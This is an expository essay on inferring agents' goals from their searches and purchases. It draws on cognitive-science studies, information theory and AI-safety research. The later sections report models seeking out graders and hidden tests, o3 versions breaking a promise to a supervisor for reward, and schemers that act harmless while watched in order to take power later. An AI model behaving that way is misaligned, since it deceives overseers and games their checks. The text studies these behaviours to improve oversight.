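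The figure of 0.91 slightly overstates the full model's success with desires. People's ratings of what the student liked depended almost entirely on which of seven general types of route he took, and the model's predictions for individual animations explained nothing further. Baker and colleagues also left out five animations that showed behavior no rational agent would produce.

Baker and colleagues measured agreement with human observers. Their study could not test whether inferences about the agent's desires were correct, because the agent was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires. They think such inferences may well be accurate when someone is walking towards food, since people probably plan simple movements efficiently. They add that observers may wrongly expect the same rationality in areas where people plan badly.

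One could say that the student in the study had an immediate goal, to see which truck was behind the building, and a further goal, to get lunch. The model doesn't give the agent a separate goal of finding things out, but it can still predict some searches because they help the agent get what it wants. For example, if the building had a window, the model would sometimes predict that the student would first go and look through it.

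### Separating knowledge, price and desire

In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger studied a search where the confound is especially clear. Forty adults watched an explorer decide whether to fetch a map before looking for treasure on an island. They judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much the explorer expected the map to show. Skipping the map might mean that the explorer knew the way, thought the map was useless, or didn't want to walk that far. Fetching it doesn't prove ignorance either, because people often check what they already know when checking is easy.

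A model in which explorers weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it matched the participants' judgments closely, with a correlation of 0.86. In an invented example that shows why effort matters, the map is worth 0.5 to an explorer who doesn't know where the treasure is and nothing to one who does, and β = 4. If the effort of fetching the map subtracts 0.1 from its value, the explorer who knows is about 3.6 times as likely to skip it as the one who doesn't. If the effort subtracts 0.6, neither explorer has much reason to fetch the map, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

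In this example, the observer assumes that the explorer wants the treasure. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes a method that instead estimates an agent's rewards and beliefs together. The method assumes that the agent acts sensibly given its beliefs, but that those beliefs may be false.

They tested it on a simulated animal that looked for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and coloured lights gave an unreliable hint about whether a box had any. The animal had to press a button to open a box, and both pressing and walking between the boxes carried a penalty. It also had false beliefs. For example, it thought that when the first box was empty, food had a 20% chance of appearing there at each step, but the true chance was 15%. The method looked for the beliefs and penalties that would make the animal's behaviour over 5,000 steps most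 probable.

The method's estimates came close to the true values, but they made the animal too hopeful, as if it expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than it really did. An animal that hopeful would press the button more, so the method also overestimated how much the animal disliked pressing it. The two errors largely cancelled, so when Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal using the estimated values, it pressed, walked and waited about as often as the original.

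They expect more data to shrink these errors. The same trade-off probably affects any observer who has to estimate beliefs and desires at once. An AI agent that rarely queries a database may think the database is poor or may find queries expensive, and both explanations could fit a short record almost equally well. Changing the price of a query would help separate them, since an agent that finds the database useless shouldn't use it much more when queries become free.

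### What behaviour alone can't settle

More data can't resolve every ambiguity of this kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits that behaviour if the observer is free to assume any planner.

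For the student and the food trucks, at least four pairs fit equally well:

| How he plans | What he wants |
| --- | --- |
| Sensibly | Mexican food most, then Korean, then Lebanese |
| By doing the opposite of what would serve his wants | The exact reverse |
| By taking this route whatever he wants | Nothing |
| By taking whatever step is most rewarding right now | To take exactly the steps he took |

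The likelihood ratio between any two of these pairs is 1 for this walk. If the observer chooses each planner to fit everything the student does, the ratio will also be 1 for every future walk. This problem is therefore worse than the more familiar difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning, some of which an observer can overcome by watching an agent in many environments.

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The last two pairs in the table take hardly more code than the behaviour itself, since they just repeat it. Reversing both the wants and the planning adds only a couple of minus signs, so the second pair is about as simple as the first. A realistic account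 of a person's wants and biases is probably more complex than the pairs that just repeat the behaviour. They acknowledge that these results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

One reply is that the same argument would also undermine explanations in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and someone could always invent a "law" that lists everything that happens. Physicists don't worry about this, because a long list is a much worse explanation than a short law. Likewise, a mind with a few wants and a way of pursuing them might be the shortest explanation of a long record of behaviour, even if that mind is complex. Proving that the sensible pair of wants and method is complex doesn't prove that something simpler would produce the same behaviour.

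This reply works fairly well against the pairs that only repeat the behaviour. It is weaker against the reversed pair, which predicts the agent's actions just as well and is only slightly longer. Which pair is right doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict the agent, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to help the agent get what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about wants or planning that don't come from the behaviour. They point out that people often agree on when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. Jarrett and colleagues accept that some assumptions are necessary, but argue that they needn't be as strong as assuming perfect rationality. An investigator can fix the parts that seem secure and estimate the rest.

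For an AI agent, the reversed pair would be a system that wants to prevent a cure but reliably does whatever most advances one. No purchase or search could be evidence against this explanation, so an observer has to reject it because it is improbable to begin with. That seems reasonable, since it is hard to see how training would produce such a system. Smaller departures from rationality are harder to dismiss. An agent that keeps rereading the same files may want to be very sure of something, or it may keep losing track of what it has read.

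An observer can sometimes learn how an agent plans from tasks where its goal is clear, then use that knowledge where the goal is in doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that learns a planner in roughly this way. For example, if an agent forgets what it has read even on simple assigned tasks, an observer can infer little about what it wants from its rereading elsewhere. The method assumes that the agent plans the same way in both settings, which an observer can't confirm from behaviour in the unclear cases alone.

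## How much one search reveals, and how weak evidence adds up

Baker and colleagues couldn't check whether people had inferred the hungry student's desires correctly, because he had no real ones. Researchers can check observers' accuracy by telling real people what to find out and then asking observers to work out what those people were looking for.

### Shaking a box to learn what is inside

In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to work out what was inside. In one round each player tried to work out how many objects the box held, and in the other what shape they were. Observers then watched two silent videos of the same player and judged which came from which round. An observer guessing at random would be right half the time.

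In the first experiment, 16 players decided whether the box held 5 coins or 15, and whether it held a ball or a cube. Every player got both answers right. The 100 observers, who had no training or feedback, matched the videos to the rounds 76.2% of the time. The two rounds often looked different, with players shaking the box up and down to judge number and tilting it from side to side to judge shape.

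Observers might have been detecting whether players succeeded rather than what they were trying to learn. The second experiment therefore used a harder game, with three possible numbers of coins and three possible shapes. Only 4 of 18 players got both answers right. Observers' accuracy fell to 65.9%, but it was still above chance for players who got both answers wrong.

The videos might also have revealed what was in the box rather than what the player wanted to know, because a boxful of coins moves differently from a single solid object. In the third experiment, the box always held the same 20 small cubes, though the players didn't know this. Accuracy was 63.7%, which is the best estimate of how much the goal alone showed in the players' movements. That is about two percentage points below the second experiment, so most of the drop from 76.2% probably came from the harder game and the new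 players rather than from removing the difference in contents.

Croom and colleagues then showed the same videos to new observers with much less explanation, telling them only that some players wanted to know the number of objects and others the shape. Accuracy was again 63.7%. When observers were asked an open question about why these people were shaking boxes, 75% gave an answer about seeking information. Once the observers knew that the players were guessing the contents, 74% mentioned number or shape, and they named the right one more often than the wrong one.

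In a follow-up, *Learning looks different from doing*, observers could also tell whether people were shaking a box to learn about it or to do something, such as shuffle the contents. When observers mislabelled a video, they tended to confuse one kind of learning with another, so it seems easier to tell that someone is trying to learn something than to tell what they are trying to learn.

### Reading a viewer's task from eye movements

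Psychologists have argued for much longer about eye movements. In 1967 Alfred Yarbus published recordings of one person looking at Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, in which a man walks in on a family. The person viewed the painting for three minutes under each of seven instructions, such as to estimate the family's wealth, give the people's ages, or judge how long the visitor had been away. The gaze paths looked strikingly different, which suggested that an observer could infer the task from the path.

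We might expect this to be hard, because moving one's eyes takes almost no effort, and searches that take little effort usually reveal less about the searcher's goals than those that take more.

Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested the idea in 2012. Viewers looked at photographs in order to memorise them, guess the decade, judge how well the people knew each other, or judge how wealthy they were. A computer program that used summary statistics, such as the number and length of the viewer's pauses, identified the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Programs could identify the photograph and the viewer better than chance, so the recordings contained information, but not enough about the task for this method to detect. Human judges who saw the gaze paths drawn over the photographs also failed to identify the task.

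*Defending Yarbus* (Borji and Itti, 2014) reanalysed the same recordings with a different method and identified the task 34.1% of the time. Another reanalysis, *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, reached 37.9%. Both results beat chance, so the recordings contained information about the task that the first analysis had missed, though both new methods were still wrong most of the time. Borji and Itti also recorded 21 people viewing 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven instructions, and identified the task 24.2% of the time against a chance level of 14.3%.

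Haji-Abolhassani and Clark reported a much higher figure for the four photograph tasks, 59.6%, with a model of how the gaze moves from one place to the next. Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (2021), describe this as another reanalysis of the 2012 recordings. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (2026), say that the two researchers repeated the experiment. If so, better data may partly explain the better result.

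Other studies used different tasks or more viewers:

| What the viewers were doing | Tasks | Chance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yarbus's seven tasks, 21 viewers | 7 | 14.3% | 24.2% |
| Yarbus's seven tasks, 144 viewers | 7 | 14.3% | 54.4% |
| Searching, memorising or rating scenes | 3 | 33.3% | 53.7% |
| Searching, memorising, reading or scanning fake text | 4 | 25% | 75.3% |
| Searching or looking freely | 2 | 50% | 97.3% |

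The result with 144 viewers comes from Fačevicová and colleagues, who gave a simple program the total time each viewer spent on each of seven parts of Repin's painting. Viewers asked to judge how long the visitor had been away spent more than half their time looking at him. When the program used only shares of viewing time, its accuracy was 51.7%, and it often mistook remembering people's clothes for judging their ages, since both require looking at the people. The 54.4% may be somewhat inflated because everyone did the seven tasks in the same order with the same painting. Viewers generally looked for less time in the last task, so the program could partly have been detecting how often a viewer had already seen the picture.

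The 75.3% figure is for tasks that are easier to tell apart. Two of the tasks in *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* (Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2013) showed lines of text or text-like shapes, and eyes move along a line of text in a distinctive way whatever the reader wants from it. When the study compared only searching and memorising, both done with photographs, accuracy was 83% on one day and 80% on another, against a chance level of 50%. The program used only the length and number of people's pauses and how far their eyes jumped, not where they looked.

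People can do this too, at least for some tasks. Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017), in *Human classifier*, showed untrained students the eye movements of someone searching a scene for a small letter, memorising the scene, or rating how pleasant it was. The students recognised 62% of the searches when the viewer's pauses appeared as dots on a black background, but only 45% when the scene was visible behind the dots. Chance was 33%. For memorising, their best result was 41%.

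The dispute now seems mostly settled in Yarbus's favour. Tasks do affect eye movements, and programs can detect this. But accuracy ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect, depending on how different the tasks are and how good the method is. So an observer may fail to infer a goal from somebody's searches even when the searches contain evidence of it.

### Measuring the evidence in bits

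Being right 54% of the time is impressive with seven tasks and poor with two. Mutual information puts such results on one scale. It is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a goal G and an action A, the definition that van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What Do You Want to do Today?*, use gives:

I(G; A) = H(G) − H(G | A)

H(G) is the entropy of the goal before the observer sees the action, and H(G | A) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. With two equally likely goals, H(G) is 1 bit. An action that always reveals the goal provides that whole bit, and one that is equally likely under both goals provides none.

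This gives a way to measure the goal signal. In the earlier example, each agent can use only one of the facts and looks it up 88% of the time, so a lookup provides about 0.47 bits of information about the agent's goal. When both facts are useful to both agents and each agent looks up its preferred one only 60% of the time, a lookup provides about 0.03 bits.

Because mutual information is an average, it can be small even when one possible action would be very revealing. For example, 30% of cure-seeking agents and 2% of trading agents download the protein database described earlier. A download is therefore 15-to-1 evidence that an agent is cure-seeking. But if the two kinds of agent are equally common, monitoring the database provides only 0.12 bits per agent on average, because most agents of both kinds don't download it. Mutual information is useful for deciding which sources to monitor,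 and the likelihood ratio is useful for interpreting what an agent has just done.

If the possible goals are equally likely, an observer's accuracy also sets a minimum for how much information the behaviour contained about the goal. Being right 63.7% of the time with two options requires at least 0.05 bits. Borji and Itti's 34.1% with four tasks requires at least 0.03 bits. The 54.4% with seven tasks requires at least 0.63 bits, out of the 2.8 needed to identify the task with certainty.

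### How much of its goal an agent has to use

Van Dijk and colleagues approach the same quantity from the agent's side, asking how much information about its goal an agent must use when choosing what to do. If the goal could be to reach any of several places, and going north is a good move for all of them, the agent can go north without consulting its goal.

To find the minimum, they look for the way of acting that makes this as small as possible (with λ in place of their β, which has another meaning here):

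I(G; A | S) − λ · E[U]

S is the agent's current situation, and I(G; A | S) is the mutual information between its goal and its action, given that situation. E[U] is how well the agent can expect to do, and λ is the weight on this relative to using little information. As λ grows without limit, I(G; A | S) becomes the least goal information an agent can use and still act as well as possible. Van Dijk and colleagues call this the *relevant goal information*.

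For example, the robot heading for one of the two top corners of a grid can make its four upward moves first. It needs 0 bits of information about its goal for each of those moves, then 1 bit to choose between left and right.

Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the minimum for every square of a larger grid with six rooms, where the goal could be any square in a room. The agent needed the most goal information where routes to different doorways crossed, and little in remote squares, where most goals lay in the same direction. It could also achieve close to 90% of the best possible performance with as little as half the goal information needed for the best performance.

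The same number measures what an onlooker learns, because mutual information is symmetric. So an agent that uses as little information about its goal as possible also reveals as little as possible, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Van Dijk and colleagues think living things may do this because processing information takes energy. If AI agents also tend to put off decisions until they have to make them, an observer should pay most attention to the points where different goals first require different searches.

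### Adding up clues

Weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Each new likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so the logarithms of the ratios add:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(ratio 1) + ln(ratio 2) + …

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose there are two candidate goals, and each clue points to the true one with probability p. A clue that points the right way adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true goal, and one that points the wrong way subtracts the same amount. The expected gain from each clue is therefore:

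(2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p))

To get from even odds to 100 to 1, an observer needs a total of ln(100), or about 4.6. With the accuracies from the box-shaking experiments as values of p, that takes:

| Probability that a clue is right | Likelihood ratio of one clue | Expected gain per clue | Clues needed for 100 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.762 | 3.2 | 0.61 | About 8 |
| 0.659 | 1.9 | 0.21 | About 22 |
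| 0.637 | 1.8 | 0.15 | About 30 |

The number of clues an observer needs rises quickly as their accuracy approaches chance. Clues that are right 63.7% of the time have about half the margin over chance of clues that are right 76.2% of the time, so an observer needs about four times as many.

These numbers are also averages, and a particular run of clues can give stronger or weaker evidence. With eight clues at p = 0.762, the observer has about a 71% chance of reaching odds of 100 to 1 and about a 2% chance of ending with odds that favour the wrong goal.

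The calculation is only an illustration, because observers in the experiments compared two videos and knew that one came from each round. A standard model of such comparisons assumes that each video gives the observer a noisy impression that follows a bell curve. Under that model, the same observers would be right about 69% and 60% of the time with one video, instead of 76.2% and 63.7% with two. They would then need about 15 and 60 clues to reach odds of 100 to 1. The clues would also have to be independent, and thirty videos of one player wouldn't be, since they would all show that player's habits.

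### Ten searches that count as one

Two clues are independent here if, once the goal is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Searches often aren't independent, because several of them have the same cause other than the goal.

Suppose an observer logs an agent making ten searches about the same protein. 30% of cure-seeking agents and 10% of trading agents would make each search, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the searches were independent, their combined ratio would be 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. With trading agents four times as common as cure-seeking agents, the odds would then be about 14,762 to 1 that the agent seeks a cure.

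But suppose the agent typed only one query, and its search tool automatically reworded it in nine other ways and sent all ten. Once the first query is known, the other nine are certain under either goal, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1:

combined ratio = 3 × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 3

The correct odds that the agent seeks a cure are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. An observer who treated the searches as independent would be almost certain that it seeks a cure, even though it is still more likely to be a trader.

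Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the evidence from each search follows a bell curve and any two searches have the same correlation r once the goal is known, then n searches are worth as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Ten searches with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent searches. With a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much as 5.3, and adding more searches could never raise that total above 10.

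Bahle and colleagues' experiment may have a problem of this kind. All the searching clips came from one viewer, all the memorising clips from a second and all the rating clips from a third. The researchers chose viewers whose eye movements were typical of the whole group, but the students may still have been responding partly to differences between the three viewers.

Yue, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential effects of free viewing and goal-directed search on visual attention*, provide some evidence of how ignoring correlations affects accuracy. They gave several standard programs the same eight statistics about people's eye movements and had each program judge whether the person was searching for something or looking freely. The best was right 95.5% of the time. (The 97.3% in the table above is for a larger neural network that also saw the pictures.) The worst, at 76.5%, was naive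 Bayes, a method that adds up clues as if they were independent. Yue and colleagues suggest that this assumption may explain its poor result. It can't be the full explanation, since Henderson and colleagues also used naive Bayes and did fairly well. Counting the same evidence several times always makes an observer too confident, but it only sometimes changes their best guess.

### Wrong models, missing goals and rare goals

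Even independent clues can mislead an observer who has the wrong model of the agent. Overestimating β, for instance, makes every clue seem stronger than it is, and the error grows as the clues add up. If the observer's β is twice the true one, odds that start even and should rise to 100 to 1 can reach 10,000 to 1.

Being wrong about which goal a clue supports is worse. Suppose the observer thinks that a certain kind of search indicates the true goal 63.7% of the time, but for this agent it does so only 45% of the time. Each search then moves the odds slightly towards the wrong goal on average, and after about 80 searches the observer will favour that goal by 100 to 1. Collecting more data, which normally corrects for bad luck, makes this mistake worse.

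Models can also become less accurate when circumstances change. Henderson and colleagues trained a separate model for each viewer. These models identified the four tasks about 75% of the time when the training and test recordings came from the same day, but about 68% of the time when they were made two days apart. An observer who kept trusting each clue as much as before would be overconfident.

The true goal may also be missing from the list. Suppose an observer considers only two goals, finding a cure and trading, but the agent is gathering material for a news article about a new drug. It makes five independent searches, each with a probability of 30% if the agent seeks a cure, 10% if it is trading and 60% if it is working on the article. The five searches favour the cure over trading by 243 to 1, so an observer who started with even odds would be over 99% sure that the agent seeks a cure.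 But the same searches favour the article over the cure by 32 to 1.

The observer could not detect this from the odds between the two listed goals. A better check is whether, under every listed goal, the searches are much less probable than searches by agents with that goal usually are. Nearly all the experiments above avoided the problem by giving the observer or program a complete list of possible goals. The exception is the open question about why people were shaking boxes. Even then, the researchers confirmed that the players were guessing the contents before asking observers what exactly the players wanted to know.

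Finally, the goal an observer worries about most may be very rare. Suppose one agent in 10,000 has a dangerous goal, and an agent makes searches that are 100 times as likely if it has that goal as if it doesn't. The probability that this agent has the goal is still only about 1%. If the observer checks all 10,000 agents, as many as 100 of the harmless ones could produce evidence at least that strong by chance.

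Enough independent clues can overcome a low prior. Getting from 1 in 10,000 to odds of 100 to 1 takes about 23 clues at p = 0.762 and about 90 at p = 0.637. Starting from even odds, it takes 8 clues at p = 0.762. But if the clues have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most about 10 independent ones. Even at p = 0.762, that would typically raise the probability of the dangerous goal from 1 in 10,000 to only about 4%.

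## From an immediate goal to a terminal one

With enough independent clues, an observer can become almost certain of an agent's immediate goal. The terminal goal behind it is harder to identify, and more clues may not help. Agents with very different terminal goals often share an immediate goal, and until they reach it they buy and read much the same things.

### The data-processing inequality

Call the terminal goal T, the immediate goal S and the acquisition A. Suppose T affects A only through S. This means that, once we know the agent's immediate goal, the probability of each purchase or search is the same whatever the agent ultimately wants. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then limits what an acquisition can reveal:

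I(T; A) ≤ I(T; S)

Here I is mutual information, so an acquisition gives an observer, on average, no more bits about the terminal goal than learning the immediate goal directly would. This is because knowing both S and A is at least as informative about T as knowing A alone. But A adds nothing about T for someone who already knows S, so knowing both is exactly as informative as knowing S.

Suppose an agent has one of four equally likely terminal goals, and each makes it more or less likely that the agent will train a forecasting model. An observer then learns for certain that training such a model is its immediate goal:

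| Terminal goal | Chance that it leads to training a model | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cure | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Trading profits | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Better weather forecasts | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| A history of medicine | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The observer started with 2 bits of uncertainty about the terminal goal and still has about 1.9.

The observer usually sees only purchases. Suppose 95% of agents that are training a model rent a large block of processors, and 5% of other agents do. If this agent rents one, the probability that it is training a model rises from 75% to 98%, and the probability that it seeks a cure rises from 25% to just under 30%.

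Further purchases can't improve the inference much. However many the observer sees, the odds that the agent wants a cure rather than a history of medicine can't rise above 3 to 1, and the first three goals stay equally likely. The immediate goal causes all the purchases, so together they can't provide more evidence about anything beyond it than knowing the immediate goal would.

The limit applies only on average. If the observer learns that the agent is *not* training a model, the probability of the history rises from 25% to 70%, a gain of 0.64 bits. The average gain over both possible results is 0.24 bits.

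### Where a terminal goal still shows

The limit no longer holds if the terminal goal affects the acquisition in another way. It often does, because an immediate goal like "train a forecasting model" leaves many details unspecified, including how good the model has to be.

A trader profits from every improvement in its forecasts, so it should keep buying computing power until the next processor would cost more than it brings in. A researcher who only needs to know which of two drugs works better has enough computing power once the answer is clear. If processors become cheaper after the model already works, the trader should buy more and the researcher shouldn't, so an observer can use their purchases to tell them apart. This test isn't foolproof, since the researcher might keep buying processors just to recheck the result, like Bostrom's paperclip agent.

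Terminal goals also differ in how far ahead they lead an agent to plan. If processors cost 1 unit a month to rent and 12 to buy, an agent with a three-month project should rent them. Buying makes sense if the agent expects to use them for more than a year or to resell them. Purchases that pay off only after the agent should have reached its immediate goal are therefore worth watching, especially if they slow its progress towards that goal. But an agent that expects its project to run late might make some of the same purchases.

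The means an agent refuses can also reveal its goals. An agent that wants a cure because it cares about patients might turn down medical records obtained without consent, even if they would improve its model. A refusal shows little if the agent has another way to finish the task. If only the forbidden route would work, as in some of the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a refusal is better evidence that the agent cares about something besides the task.

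What the agent does after reaching its immediate goal may be the best evidence of its terminal goal. Suppose the agent uses the finished model to study drug molecules, and that 50% of agents seeking a cure would do this, along with 10% of traders, 10% of historians and 2% of weather forecasters. The probability that the agent is seeking a cure then rises from 30% to about 77%. Seeing this use provides about 0.8 bits of information, nearly eight times as much as learning the immediate goal did. However, many AI agents hand their result to a user and stop, so the observer never sees what they would have done with it.

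### Wanting a high score

AI developers face a practical version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually automated) scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model might come to pursue the score rather than what the developers wanted the score to measure.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They note that it can be terminal or instrumental. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants it in order to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. Their definition doesn't separate the two, because they behave alike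 under oversight.

Some of the evidence that models pursue scores at all comes from what they look for. Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025 that some intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model often searched for the grader and read it. Højmark and colleagues found such searches in up to a third of samples in their own tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests.

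Searches like these suggest, but don't prove, that the score is an immediate goal, since a model that wants to do the task properly might also open a test file to check what the task requires. They reveal almost nothing about whether the score is also the terminal goal. A grading script is about as useful to a model that wants the score for its own sake as to one that needs it for something else, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

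Other information would better distinguish a model that cares only about its current score from one that wants influence later. A document about how the developer will choose which model to release is worthless to the first model but could be valuable to the second. Looking for that document would therefore be some evidence that a model has a further goal, unless the model was reading everything it could find.

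### Changing what a model believes about its grader

For their main measurement, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether the models' behaviour changed, rather than relying on searches. They did this because a model that pursues the score and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

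They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured the gap:

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it

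A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over users'. The documents had to make these preferences conflict because earlier attempts described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other party shared it. If both want the same thing, writing code the grader likes is also a way to please users.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader. The researchers think the training hadn't fully worked on that model.

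They then tested four versions of o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced much smaller changes. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

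| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it expected to be rewarded for it.

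This is good evidence that these versions of o3 pursued the grader's approval, at least on tasks like these. But it comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and the extra training may also have changed the models in other ways. It doesn't show whether the models wanted approval for its own sake, though a variation of the experiment might. Højmark and colleagues note that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying graders that can no longer affect what it cares about. If researchers could convince a model that its score would have no further consequences, the model should keep pursuing the score if it is a terminal reward-seeker and stop if it is an instrumental one.

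### A goal or a habit

The explanation may be simpler than either kind of reward-seeking. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model looked for it anyway. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected its stored data directly, and finally searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests.

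They did this mostly on the hardest problems. The value of information predicts this, since finding the answer helps most when a model can't work it out alone. Gui, however, regards the searches as a learned shortcut. Earlier training environments did leak answers, so training rewarded looking for them. If Gui is right, the searches are evidence of what worked in training, and the model may not be searching in order to achieve any goal about its score.

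An observer could test this by convincing a model that the answer isn't there. A model that searches because it wants a high score should then stop, while one that searches out of habit might carry on. Højmark and colleagues tried something related with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. Both models had become more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. When the grader's preferred style changed, one model's use of that style shifted by 86 percentage points on average, up from 33 before the training, and the other's shifted by 15, up from 2. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so at least the first model had probably learned something broader than a habit of using those tricks.

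### What could separate the two kinds

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* tries in more detail to separate models that want to do well in training for its own sake from those with a further end. It is a theoretical essay about idealised cases. Its central example of the first kind is a model that wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. A "schemer" wants a high reward in order to gain power for some long-term purpose. An "influence-seeker" falls between the two. It wants to keep shaping what the AI does, as an end in itself, and will give up reward if necessary.

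| What to watch | Reward-seeker | Influence-seeker | Schemer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How far ahead it plans | To the end of the episode | Until the developer selects or deploys a model | Possibly decades |
| Whether it accepts an honest offer of maximum reward | Yes | No | No |
| What it wants after getting the reward | Perhaps nothing more | To stay in use | Its long-term goal |

The honest offer in the second row is an experiment in which developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model would understand that they might not deploy it if it accepted. A pure reward-seeker shouldn't mind that, but the other two should.

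Cheating on tasks doesn't distinguish the three. Redwood Research points out that a schemer might also need to cheat for high scores, because otherwise training could change its goals.

The offer works only if the model believes it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90% of reward-seekers and 10% of schemers would accept an offer they believed, and that only 10% of either kind would accept one they didn't believe. If every model believes the offer, accepting it favours reward-seeking by 9 to 1, and refusing it favours scheming by 9 to 1. If only one model in five believes it, those ratios fall to 2.6 to 1 and about 1.2 to 1. Redwood Research expects credibility to be a problem, and warns that training models on the results could teach them to distrust such offers.

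How much is enough can also change over time. The essay describes an influence-seeker that is already deployed and can't gain much more influence soon. Once its near-term wants are satisfied, even a slight interest in long-term influence could begin to govern its choices. An observer who had correctly identified its main goal during training would then mispredict its next actions.

Real models probably have mixed motives, so these categories may never fit exactly, but the distinction still matters for safety. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models that mainly want to do well in training and tests are in many ways notably safer than schemers.

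### An agent that knows someone is watching

So far, the agent has had no reason to care what an observer might infer from its choices. If it expects people to stop it or change it when they discover its goal, it may have reason to choose as a harmless agent would. This is worthwhile for the agent when:

value given up < added chance of discovery × penalty

Suppose the choice that best serves an agent's goal also raises the chance of discovery by 5 percentage points, and discovery would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5. The agent should therefore make the harmless choice if that means giving up only 2, but not if it means giving up 10.

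This weakens the evidence from harmless choices. If all harmless agents make a certain choice and only 20% of dangerous ones do, seeing that choice favours harmlessness by 5 to 1. If the dangerous agents know that someone is watching and 90% of them make the same choice, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. Refusals also become harder to interpret, because an agent might turn down a forbidden shortcut either on principle or for fear of discovery.

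An agent's good behavior on small matters is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when more is at stake. It may have more to gain by misbehaving, and less to fear from punishment if it becomes powerful enough to prevent it. Redwood Research makes this point about influence-seekers, which might do nothing especially dangerous until they are confident that they can take power.

The penalty also has to fall within the period the agent's goal covers. A model whose only goal is a high reward on this episode has little reason to avoid a penalty that developers would impose next month. So agents with longer-term goals, which observers most want to find, are the most likely to imitate harmless ones.

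### How often models consider that they are in a test

An agent can respond this way only if it suspects that someone is watching, and recent models often do. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported its latest tests on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

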